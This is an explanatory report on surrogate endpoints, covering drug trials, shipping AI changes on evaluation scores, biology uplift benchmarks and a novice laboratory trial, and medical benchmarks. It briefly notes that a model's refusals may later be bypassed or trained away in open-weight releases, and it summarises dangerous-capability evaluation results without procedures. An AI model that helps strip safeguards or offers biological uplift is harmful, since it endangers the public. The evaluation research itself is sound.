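| Invented example | Marker without the drug | Survival without the drug | Marker on the drug | Survival on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of patients | Off | 90% | On | 88% |
| 30% of patients | On | 95% | Off | 85% |
| All patients | On in 30% | 91.5% | On in 70% | 87.1% |

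The drug raises the share of patients whose marker is on from 30 to 70 percent. Having the marker on lowers survival by 2 points in the larger group (70 percent of patients) and raises it by 10 points in the smaller group (30 percent), for an average gain of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points. Yet the drug lowers survival by 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points, because it turns the marker on in the larger group and off in the smaller one, which can't be seen from either average.

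The usual check would not detect a problem, because patients whose marker is on survive more often than the others in both the treated and the untreated group. If researchers had survival data for both groups, they would find that treated patients survive less often than untreated patients whether the marker is on or off, so Prentice's fourth condition fails. They would probably then look for a side effect that doesn't exist. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to unobserved confounders. In this example the confounder is the type of patient, which affects both the marker and survival.

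A stricter definition of a surrogate doesn't necessarily help. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed looking at patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without the treatment. If the surrogate is good, the treatment should not change their outcomes. This test would reveal the problem with the heart drug, because among patients whose rhythm would be suppressed either way, the death rate is still 4 percentage points higher on the drug. It would not reveal the problem with the second drug, because that drug changes the marker in every patient and leaves nobody to compare. The test is also difficult to apply, because researchers never see the same patient both with and without the treatment.

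Statisticians have kept looking for ways to rule out the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can check against observed data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that others have calculated limits on the proportion of patients whose surrogate could improve while their outcome worsens.

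### Trial-level surrogacy

Both invented drugs are counterexamples to the argument that if a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate improves survival, then the treatment improves survival. Researchers can avoid relying on this argument by checking trial-level surrogacy, as they did for viral load and amyloid plaque.

Daniels and Hughes published a Bayesian version of this approach in 1997. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) proposed measures for a single trial, including the ratio of a treatment's effect on the endpoint to its effect on the surrogate. But a single trial can't show whether the next treatment will have the same ratio. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues extended the method to many trials.

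The result can be plotted as a graph with one point per trial, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the endpoint on the vertical axis. Researchers fit a line to the points and calculate the squared correlation, or R², which is the share of the variation in effects on the endpoint that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if all the points lie on the line and 0 if the line doesn't help predict a treatment's effect on the endpoint.

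Buyse and his colleagues kept this measure separate from a second R², which describes how strongly the surrogate is associated with the endpoint in individual patients. A surrogate can score high on one and low on the other, as minimal residual disease did in myeloma, though viral load scored fairly high on both.

Fleming said that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." He described an analysis of 18 colon cancer trials, which found that the return of the cancer after surgery was a good surrogate for death, since treatments that delayed or prevented recurrence had a proportionate effect on survival. But about half of these patients relapse and die within five years, so recurrence is already close to death and using it as the endpoint saves only a modest amount of time.

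Statisticians have not agreed on an R² at which a surrogate becomes good enough. A German agency that assesses treatments has proposed cut-offs, though Weir and Taylor think the context should matter too. A more practical measure is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can conclude that the drug also affects the clinical endpoint. It depends on the slope of the line and how far the points scatter around it.

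The amyloid analysis by Ren and colleagues is a rough example. Their line had a slope of 1.41, and a drug's true benefit could easily be 0.28 points above or below the prediction. A drug would therefore have to lower the plaque signal by about 0.2 units (0.28 ÷ 1.41) before the predicted benefit was clearly above zero, or by more after allowing for uncertainty in the slope. Aducanumab passed that mark in both EMERGE and ENGAGE, but ENGAGE found no benefit.

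The line may not hold for a new kind of drug, as torcetrapib showed for cholesterol. The method reduces the risk of the surrogate paradox, but according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, passing this kind of test does not rule the paradox out completely.

### When a company can release an AI change on its score

Companies that sell AI products face a smaller version of the drug regulator's problem. Suppose a company rewrites the instructions for the language model behind its automated customer support agent, and the new version scores higher on a fixed set of test tickets. The company could release it at once, or it could first run an A/B test, which gives a random share of customers the new version and compares their outcomes with those of other customers. An A/B test is equivalent to a randomised trial with a clinical endpoint, and it takes longer than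 scoring the test tickets.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a company can release a product change based on its test score alone. Each change corresponds to a clinical trial. The surrogate effect is the change in the test score, and the outcome is what happens with real users. For the support agent, the outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays solved for seven days without a human taking over. The company needs a record of past changes for which it measured both the surrogate effect and the outcome.

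Companies usually test the grading instead. They often have a second language model grade the answers, and they compare its grades with those of human raters. High agreement shows that the model can tell good answers from bad ones, but not that users will benefit when the share of good answers rises. Customers might care more about speed, or the improved answers might be on tickets they would have solved themselves. It is also not enough for a benchmark to rank different models in the same order as users do, because that compares whole systems, while the company has to decide about one change to one system.

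Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can be perfect within each change and still be useless across changes. In his construction, a change affects users only through the score, but a higher score helps users in half of the changes and harms them in the other half. Prentice's fourth condition holds for every change, yet the size of the gain in score gives no indication of whether the next change will help.

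### How noise hides a good surrogate

A company can only estimate the true effect of a change from a limited number of test tickets and customers. Noise in the estimates makes the relationship between effects on the score and effects on the outcome look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's running example, the true effects on the score and on the outcome have an R² of 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the estimates add a noise variance of 1, so only 80 percent of the variation in the estimated effects on the score is real. For the outcome, only 50 percent is real. The company therefore calculates an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might throw away a useful test.

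The company can correct for this because it knows roughly how noisy its estimates are and can subtract the noise. Schultzberg simulated companies with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. On average, the uncorrected estimate of R² was 0.37 too low and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high. The corrected estimate for an individual company could still be far off, with a typical error of about 0.17. Small drug trials also produce noisy estimates, so noise could partly explain some of the weak correlations reported for cancer surrogates, if the researchers did not correct for it.

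The correction also assumes that the record includes changes that failed. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already done well on an informal check, the subtraction can remove more variation than the data contain, and the corrected R² can be a perfect 1.

### The shipping threshold

With the corrected figures, the company can calculate its own surrogate threshold effect. Schultzberg assumes that effects on the score and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. In his example, past changes raised the score by an average of 0.5 percentage points and the share of solved problems by 0.05 points. After a gain of *x* points in the score, the best prediction for the outcome is

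0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5),

and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. If *x* is 2.94, the prediction is about 0.28 points, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero. That leaves a 10 percent chance that the change does not help at all.

A company willing to accept that risk would release any change that raised the score by at least 2.94 points, drop any that lowered it by 3.02 or more, and run an A/B test on the rest. It would release 14 percent of its changes and drop 6 percent on the score alone. The other 80 percent would still need an A/B test, even with an R² of 0.6, which is about as strong as the relationship between progression-free and overall survival in relapsed myeloma. If the true R² were 0.3, the release threshold would rise to 4.84 points and the company could release fewer than 3 percent of its changes on the score alone. Halving the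 noise in the score would lower the release threshold from 2.94 to 2.36.

These numbers assume that the company knows the relationship exactly. Schultzberg also simulated companies that had to estimate it from their own records and aimed to keep mistaken releases below 5 percent. Of the companies with 100 past changes, 20 percent missed this target, compared with 6 percent of those with 400. The problem is more serious if some changes work differently and no one notices. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes had a weaker link to the outcome. The estimated R² was about right, but 26 percent of the changes released were mistakes, against a target of 10 percent.

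### A judge that is harsher on one version

Adding test tickets reduces random noise but not bias in the automated judge. If the judge makes the same errors on the old and new versions, every difference in score shrinks by the same factor, and the company can allow for that. If the judge is slightly harsher on the better version, the worse one can score higher.

Suppose the old version answers 63 percent of tickets well and the new one 65 percent, a real improvement of 2 points. The judge fails 95 percent of bad answers from either version. It passes 90 percent of good answers from the old version but only 87 percent from the new one, perhaps because the new style lowers its ratings. If the judge had passed good answers from both versions at the same 90 percent rate, the company would have seen an improvement of (0.90 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.70 points. The lower pass rate for the new version subtracts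 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, so the company sees a fall of 0.25 points and may abandon a good change.

This judge would pass an ordinary validation because, if the human raters are right, it agrees with them on about 92 percent of answers from the old version and 90 percent from the new one. Its errors are small, but the improvement the company is trying to detect is also small. Scoring more tickets only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. Schultzberg recommends having people grade a sample of answers from both versions to compare the judge's error rates. Bias can also favour the new version, since language models tend to rate their own text higher.

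### The test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a website that used to test several headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. After removing faulty and small tests, he had 183 pairs of headlines. He asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get, then compared the difference in ratings within each pair with the difference in clicks.

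The measurements were fairly precise, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. Even after correction, R² was only 0.023, so the ratings accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. The calculated threshold for release was a gain of 134 points on a scale that goes up to 100. The rule therefore sent every headline to an A/B test, as it should when the score is uninformative.

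The result is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general, because Schultzberg had the model rate clarity while the outcome was clicks. A headline's vagueness may itself attract clicks. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. The test still shows that a careful, repeatable score can have almost no connection with the outcome a company cares about.

Schultzberg also warns against combining different kinds of change to get a larger sample. Suppose a company's prompt edits all do slightly badly on both the score and the outcome, its model upgrades all do well on both, and the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. The combined data would still show a strong correlation, because the two groups form separate clusters and the fitted line runs from one to the other. In his numerical example, R² is zero within each group and 0.81 in the combined data.

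Benchmark comparisons across many AI models are an extreme case of this. New, strong models do better than old, weak ones on nearly everything, so almost any benchmark will correlate with usefulness across the whole range of models. That correlation is of little help in predicting which of two similarly strong models is more useful, or whether a small change to a model made it more useful.

### Why some decisions need a random audit

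Once a company starts releasing high-scoring changes without A/B testing them, it has no outcome data for those changes. It runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores, and those tests may not reveal when high scores stop predicting better results.

This could easily happen, because people who know the threshold will try to reach it. Schultzberg simulated a product team whose changes started raising the score without helping users. Beyond a certain point, higher scores went with worse results. The rule was supposed to limit mistaken releases to 10 percent, but the rate rose to 31 percent and stayed there. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of the simulations.

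The company can address this by testing a random sample of the high-scoring changes anyway. It can release each sampled change to most users and keep a small group on the old version for comparison, so the audit does not have to delay the release. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of its releases, it detected the problem in 96 percent of the simulations. The sample has to be random because, if staff audit only the changes that worry them, the results will not represent the changes they were not worried about.

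Statisticians who use AI predictions as surrogates have reached similar conclusions. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, study whether an AI model's predictions from heart tracings could stand in for heart failure when doctors evaluate a treatment. They stress that the predictions must capture whatever the treatment does to the heart, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy. They also stress that nobody can check this without outcomes from treated patients, and they correct the estimate with a small number of real outcomes. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, likewise combine predictions for everyone with true outcomes for a random subset, and show that the result is at least as precise as using the true outcomes alone.

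Drug regulation has no random audits. The FDA seldom requires outcome data after a traditional approval, so it may not learn that a surrogate no longer predicts outcomes for newer drugs. Its 2008 guidance on diabetes worked somewhat like an audit, because it applied even to drugs that looked safe.

### No graph for catastrophes

Schultzberg's method is meant for outcomes that a company can measure after every change, such as revenue, engagement or solved support tickets. It might also work for harms that are common enough to count, such as fraud or bad medical advice. The same graph for catastrophic harm would plot each AI model's score on a dangerous capability evaluation against the harm its release caused. If no release has led to a catastrophe, every point is at zero harm, and the graph can't show at what score the danger begins.

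A run of safe releases is also weak evidence. If each of 30 models had an independent 9 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that none did would still be about 6 percent (0.91 to the power of 30). An attack might also come years after the release, and investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used a model.

Random audits cannot supply the missing information, because it concerns models with high danger scores. To get it, a developer would have to release some of those models and wait to see what happened. Schultzberg's rule can allow a 10 percent risk of error because a bad change to a support agent does limited damage and the company can reverse it.

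Researchers can measure the uplift each AI model provides on a safe laboratory task and check whether models with higher benchmark scores provide more. With enough models, this would test trial-level surrogacy for laboratory performance. Researchers would still have to judge what the laboratory results imply about uplift in a real attack.

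## Biology benchmarks and a laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. About half of them could use AI models, including one that had outscored most expert virologists on a written test. Only nine people finished the three main tasks, and the people with AI models did no better than the people with just the internet.

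The trial tested a surrogate in much the same way as the Concorde trial, which checked whether patients whose CD4 counts rose also lived longer. Other researchers have measured how well models answer biology questions on their own, and how well novices answer them with a model's help. Laboratory work is closer to harm than answering questions is, but still far from an attack.

### The model's own score

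The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The experts who provided the human scores had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

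In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports scores of 43.8 percent for the leading model and 22.1 percent for the virologists. The model got more than half of the questions wrong, although the scoring counts nearly correct answers as wrong.

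The test covers practical troubleshooting, which people usually learn from experienced colleagues, so it is more relevant to misuse than a textbook quiz. O3 answered the written questions better than most virologists, but a virologist who scores 22 percent can still run an experiment. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a person using o3 could do a virologist's work.

### Novices answering questions with a model's help

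Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the VCT, to measure how much AI models help people who know little biology. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science worked through the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Everyone could search the web, and the people with models could choose from several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

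The models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, above the experts' average of 22.2 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

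The exception among the eight was Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in which novices scored 58.2 percent without models and 53.4 percent with them. The researchers gave all participants a published paper describing the method they needed, but did not give it to the models. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The result is therefore hard to interpret, but it suggests that a model adds less when people already have the right document.

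Models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices using models scored 25.3 percent. The novices had trouble judging which answers to trust. When those using models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

The study probably gets the direction of the effect right but may exaggerate its size. Only ten people took the written tests, and most were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by using a model when they weren't supposed to. But it also gave them little reason to search hard when they had only the web, which would make the models look more helpful than they'd be to someone determined to succeed.

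Earlier studies had found much smaller effects. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 improved the accuracy of answers about creating biological threats only slightly, if at all, and a RAND exercise in which AI models made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. Those studies used older models and different tasks, so the difference in results could be due to better models, easier tasks or both.

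### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI's help extends to physical laboratory work. Most participants were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first had four hours of training in using AI models.

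The participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and did not help with the work. People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The researchers assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a virus that is relatively safe to study because it can't replicate on its own.

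Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates for each task. The last row comes from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
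| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four novices with access to AI models and five without it completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models having any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

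The models seemed to help with cell culture, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, with 80 percent of those using models succeeding and 63 percent of those without. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out, so the result for everyone randomised is more reliable.

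Because so few people had finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at all at about 86 percent. The 1.42 figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after the trial, and other reasonable methods gave different results for individual tasks.

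The researchers found more consistent signs that the models helped when they split four of the tasks into smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of molecular cloning. These results are not independent, because someone who reaches the fifth step has usually completed the first four, so a few capable people in one group can improve its figures at every step. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

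### What the forecasters got wrong

In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, and the one for the model group was more than five times the actual rate.

The trial contradicts the forecast increase of 15 percentage points, because a standard calculation from the counts gives an upper limit of about 7 points for the gain from having a model. However, the forecast ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25, is just inside the trial's confidence interval. AI models might therefore double a novice's chance of finishing, but doubling a chance of 5 or 6 percent would still leave most novices unable to finish.

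Hong and colleagues had planned for even higher success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculated that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The upper end of the trial's interval was 2.62, above the first limit of 1.8 that the FDA set in its 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs. The comparison is loose because finishing a laboratory task is not itself a harm.

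### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the information needed to answer them. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the background to do this. Zhang and colleagues' results support that explanation, since novices using the models were much less accurate than the models alone, even on the same written questions.

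The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning they also often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This fits the success rates, which were higher with models in cell culture but not in cloning. People with models sent their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

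Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

Many participants may also not have used the models well. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could show what had gone wrong. Some people hardly used the models. But those who used them more, or uploaded more images, weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, which makes it harder to attribute the result simply to too little use. Heavier use may still have helped, since people may turn to a model more when they are struggling.

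Finally, the main endpoint required success in three tasks. If success in each task were independent of the others, about 1 percent of the internet group and 2 percent of the model group would have finished all three, given the rates in the table. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Probably the same capable people also did well at several tasks, in which case their ability may have mattered more than their access to a model.

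### What the trial cannot show

The trial tested models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have released much more capable models since. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the risk because people exaggerate how much unwritten skill the work requires. The analysis found that newer models could accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. But this finding measures the quality of the models' answers, and the results with o3 had already shown that good answers do not guarantee that novices will succeed.

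The trial also tested only novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, wrote for METR that studies of expert teams are essential but much harder to run. Experts vary more than novices, and success in original research is harder to define. Results from novices could therefore remain reassuring after models have begun to help more dangerous people.

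Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Other features made the work harder. Participants could not work on the tasks outside their sessions or ask anyone for advice, and they had eight weeks, while an attacker might have years and a stronger motive. Nobody knows whether these differences made the work easier or harder overall. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had one representative on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

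Finishing the core tasks is itself a surrogate for an attack. An attacker would also need to obtain a dangerous pathogen, produce enough of it and release it without being caught. A model could help with one of these steps but not with laboratory work, or it could greatly improve laboratory work but make no difference to someone who can't get the materials. The endpoint resembles delivery before 37 weeks in the Makena trial, which is closer to the harm than a laboratory measurement but still a surrogate for it.

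One trial also cannot establish trial-level surrogacy, which would require testing several models, each with its own group of users. Participants in this trial could switch freely between models, so it provides at most one data point relating benchmark scores to the help users get. It shows that models can score highly yet give users little or no measurable help, but we cannot use it to estimate how much more help to expect if scores rise by another ten points.

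### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A low score on a dangerous capability evaluation can be much more informative than a high one. If the test is easier than the real task, a model that fails it will almost certainly fail at the real task too, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, asks developers to state which scores would "rule out" a dangerous capability, which would "rule in" one, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

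The worked example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. A model that scores below 60 percent can't match a novice even on an easy written test, so the developer treats the score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A score above 60 percent is only minor evidence of expert skill, and the model then needs further testing.

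An invented example shows the size of the difference. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model would give novices dangerous help. Suppose also that 95 percent of models that would give such help score above the threshold, as do 50 percent of models that wouldn't.

- After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent.
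- After a high score, it rises from 20 percent to about 32 percent.

The low score is so reassuring only because dangerous models rarely get one. If careless testing made 40 percent of the dangerous models score below the threshold, with everything else unchanged, a model with a low score would have a 17 percent chance of being dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar problem when developers report scores only for models with safeguards in place. A model that refuses to answer will get a low score, but people may later find a way around the refusals.

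Once models beat experts, developers no longer get the low scores that suggested a model was safe. If every new model scores above the threshold, whether or not it is dangerous, the test provides no information, and the chance that a model is dangerous stays at 20 percent in the example. Righetti wrote that companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out risks while models did worse than experts, but that models now outperform experts on most of them. A harder benchmark may make low scores reassuring again for a while, but not if it is so hard that a dangerous model could fail it.

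AI developers, unlike drug companies, have relied on poor results to support releasing their products, and they steadily lose that evidence as their models improve and score higher on biology benchmarks. But a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous, so developers must decide what to do without a clear answer from the benchmark.

A laboratory trial can replace some of the lost reassurance, but it takes a long time. Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four frontier models came out while the trial was running. He therefore proposes running trials regularly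 alongside the benchmarks, perhaps twice a year, instead of one for every model.

### How developers use the evidence

Some developers treat signs of uplift as a reason to add safeguards without waiting for proof. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran small trials in which novices became notably better at planning how to acquire biological weapons. The results contributed to the company's 2025 decision to apply stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4. The measures were meant to reduce a possible risk, so Anthropic did not need to show that anyone could carry out such a plan.

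Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar evidence to support a release. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. The company tested it against 12 other open-weight models, and Beam scored well above the human experts on all four knowledge tests.

| Test | Beam | Human experts | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text-only questions) | 52% | 21.1% | Tied for 3rd |
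| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 31% | 1st |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |

Under a rule-out threshold, none of these scores is reassuring. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because it defines the rating by whether a model materially increases the risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose. Beam's high scores did not count against it because its competitors also scored high. The company also cited obstacles outside the model, such as the practical difficulty of misusing biology.

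There is a reasonable argument for judging a model against those already available. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding Beam would do little to stop an attacker. But the comparison is reassuring only if the available models are safe, and high scores on written tests can't show that they are. Small increases in capability could also add up to a large one, even if no model is materially more dangerous than its competitors when it is released.

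The company also ran its own trial with 20 people who had no scientific education beyond school. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and an expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

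Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it compared Beam with Kimi K3 and had no group without a model, so it could not measure how much either model adds to an internet search. One plan in ten scoring above zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 45 percent. The many zeros do suggest that novices with five hours and either model usually can't produce a workable plan.

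Beam refused about 65 percent of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the models it was compared with. Refusals are a weaker safeguard in an open-weight model like Beam than in one the developer hosts, because users may be able to remove them with further training. The company also can't recall the model if a later trial finds that it helps people cause harm. Righetti's proposal for regular trials assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a worrying result, so the proposal is poorly suited to a release like this one.

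Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial in which novices used models from 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but it released Beam without trial results. So the best laboratory evidence about AI and biology still comes from nine people who finished three tasks in the summer of 2025.

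## Medical, coding and safety benchmarks compared with results in use

In the novice laboratory trial, good written answers did not lead to good laboratory work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for AI medical advice in a much larger group. The researchers gave invented medical problems to 1,298 adults in the UK. AI models named a relevant illness about 95 percent of the time when given the full description of a problem. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, and did worse than people using their usual methods.

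Coding and safety benchmarks can mislead for other reasons. A coding benchmark may mark correct solutions as wrong, or its problems may have been in the model's training data. A safety benchmark may measure something several steps removed from any actual harm.

### What people did with the models' advice

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for Bean's study, including one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the illnesses they had considered. Four other doctors drew up the lists of acceptable illnesses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or what they already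 knew.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant illness were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model, which puts the control group's success rate at a little under half. Participants chose the right course of action only about 43 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing, and using a model made no significant difference.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
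|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant illness | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants often left out relevant information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of it. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people gave the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

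Even when a model named a relevant illness, participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 illnesses per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the illnesses in participants' final answers, 39 percent were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

### Would a better benchmark have predicted this?

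Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They found that each model's score on these questions was largely unrelated to the results of the people who had used that model on the matching scenario. In several cases the model scored above 80 percent and its users below 20 percent.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant illness in 61 percent of conversations, far more often than real people did. Simulated and real results were unrelated for naming an illness and only weakly related for choosing a course of action, so the simulations didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard. The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course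 of action or none did.

These comparisons cover ten scenarios but only three models, so they show more about which problems are hard than about which models are better, and they are not a real test of trial-level surrogacy. The one hint on that question is that people using GPT-4o did no better than the control group, even though GPT-4o on its own chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3.

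Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used Bean's data to estimate how much of the gap a better benchmark could close. They started from the models' 95 percent and made the test more realistic in steps:

- When patients instead of doctors wrote the questions, the rate fell to 83 percent.
- When the model and patient had a conversation instead of a single exchange, it fell to 64 percent.
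- When the patient gave the final answer instead of the model, it fell to 34 percent.

A benchmark made from real patients' conversations could therefore capture about 31 points of the gap. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, which researchers can learn only by studying people. The size of each step depends partly on the order of the changes, and Raman and colleagues do not expect the same numbers elsewhere.

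Bean's participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more or less carefully. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much better models, which could close part of the gap by asking the right questions. Doctors rely heavily on questioning patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors who had only read the referral letter and questioned the patient reached the eventually accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

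Newer models still seem to be weak at asking patients for more information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on what to tell a patient at each point in a conversation. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5 percent of the time, even with a prompt that generally improved their results.

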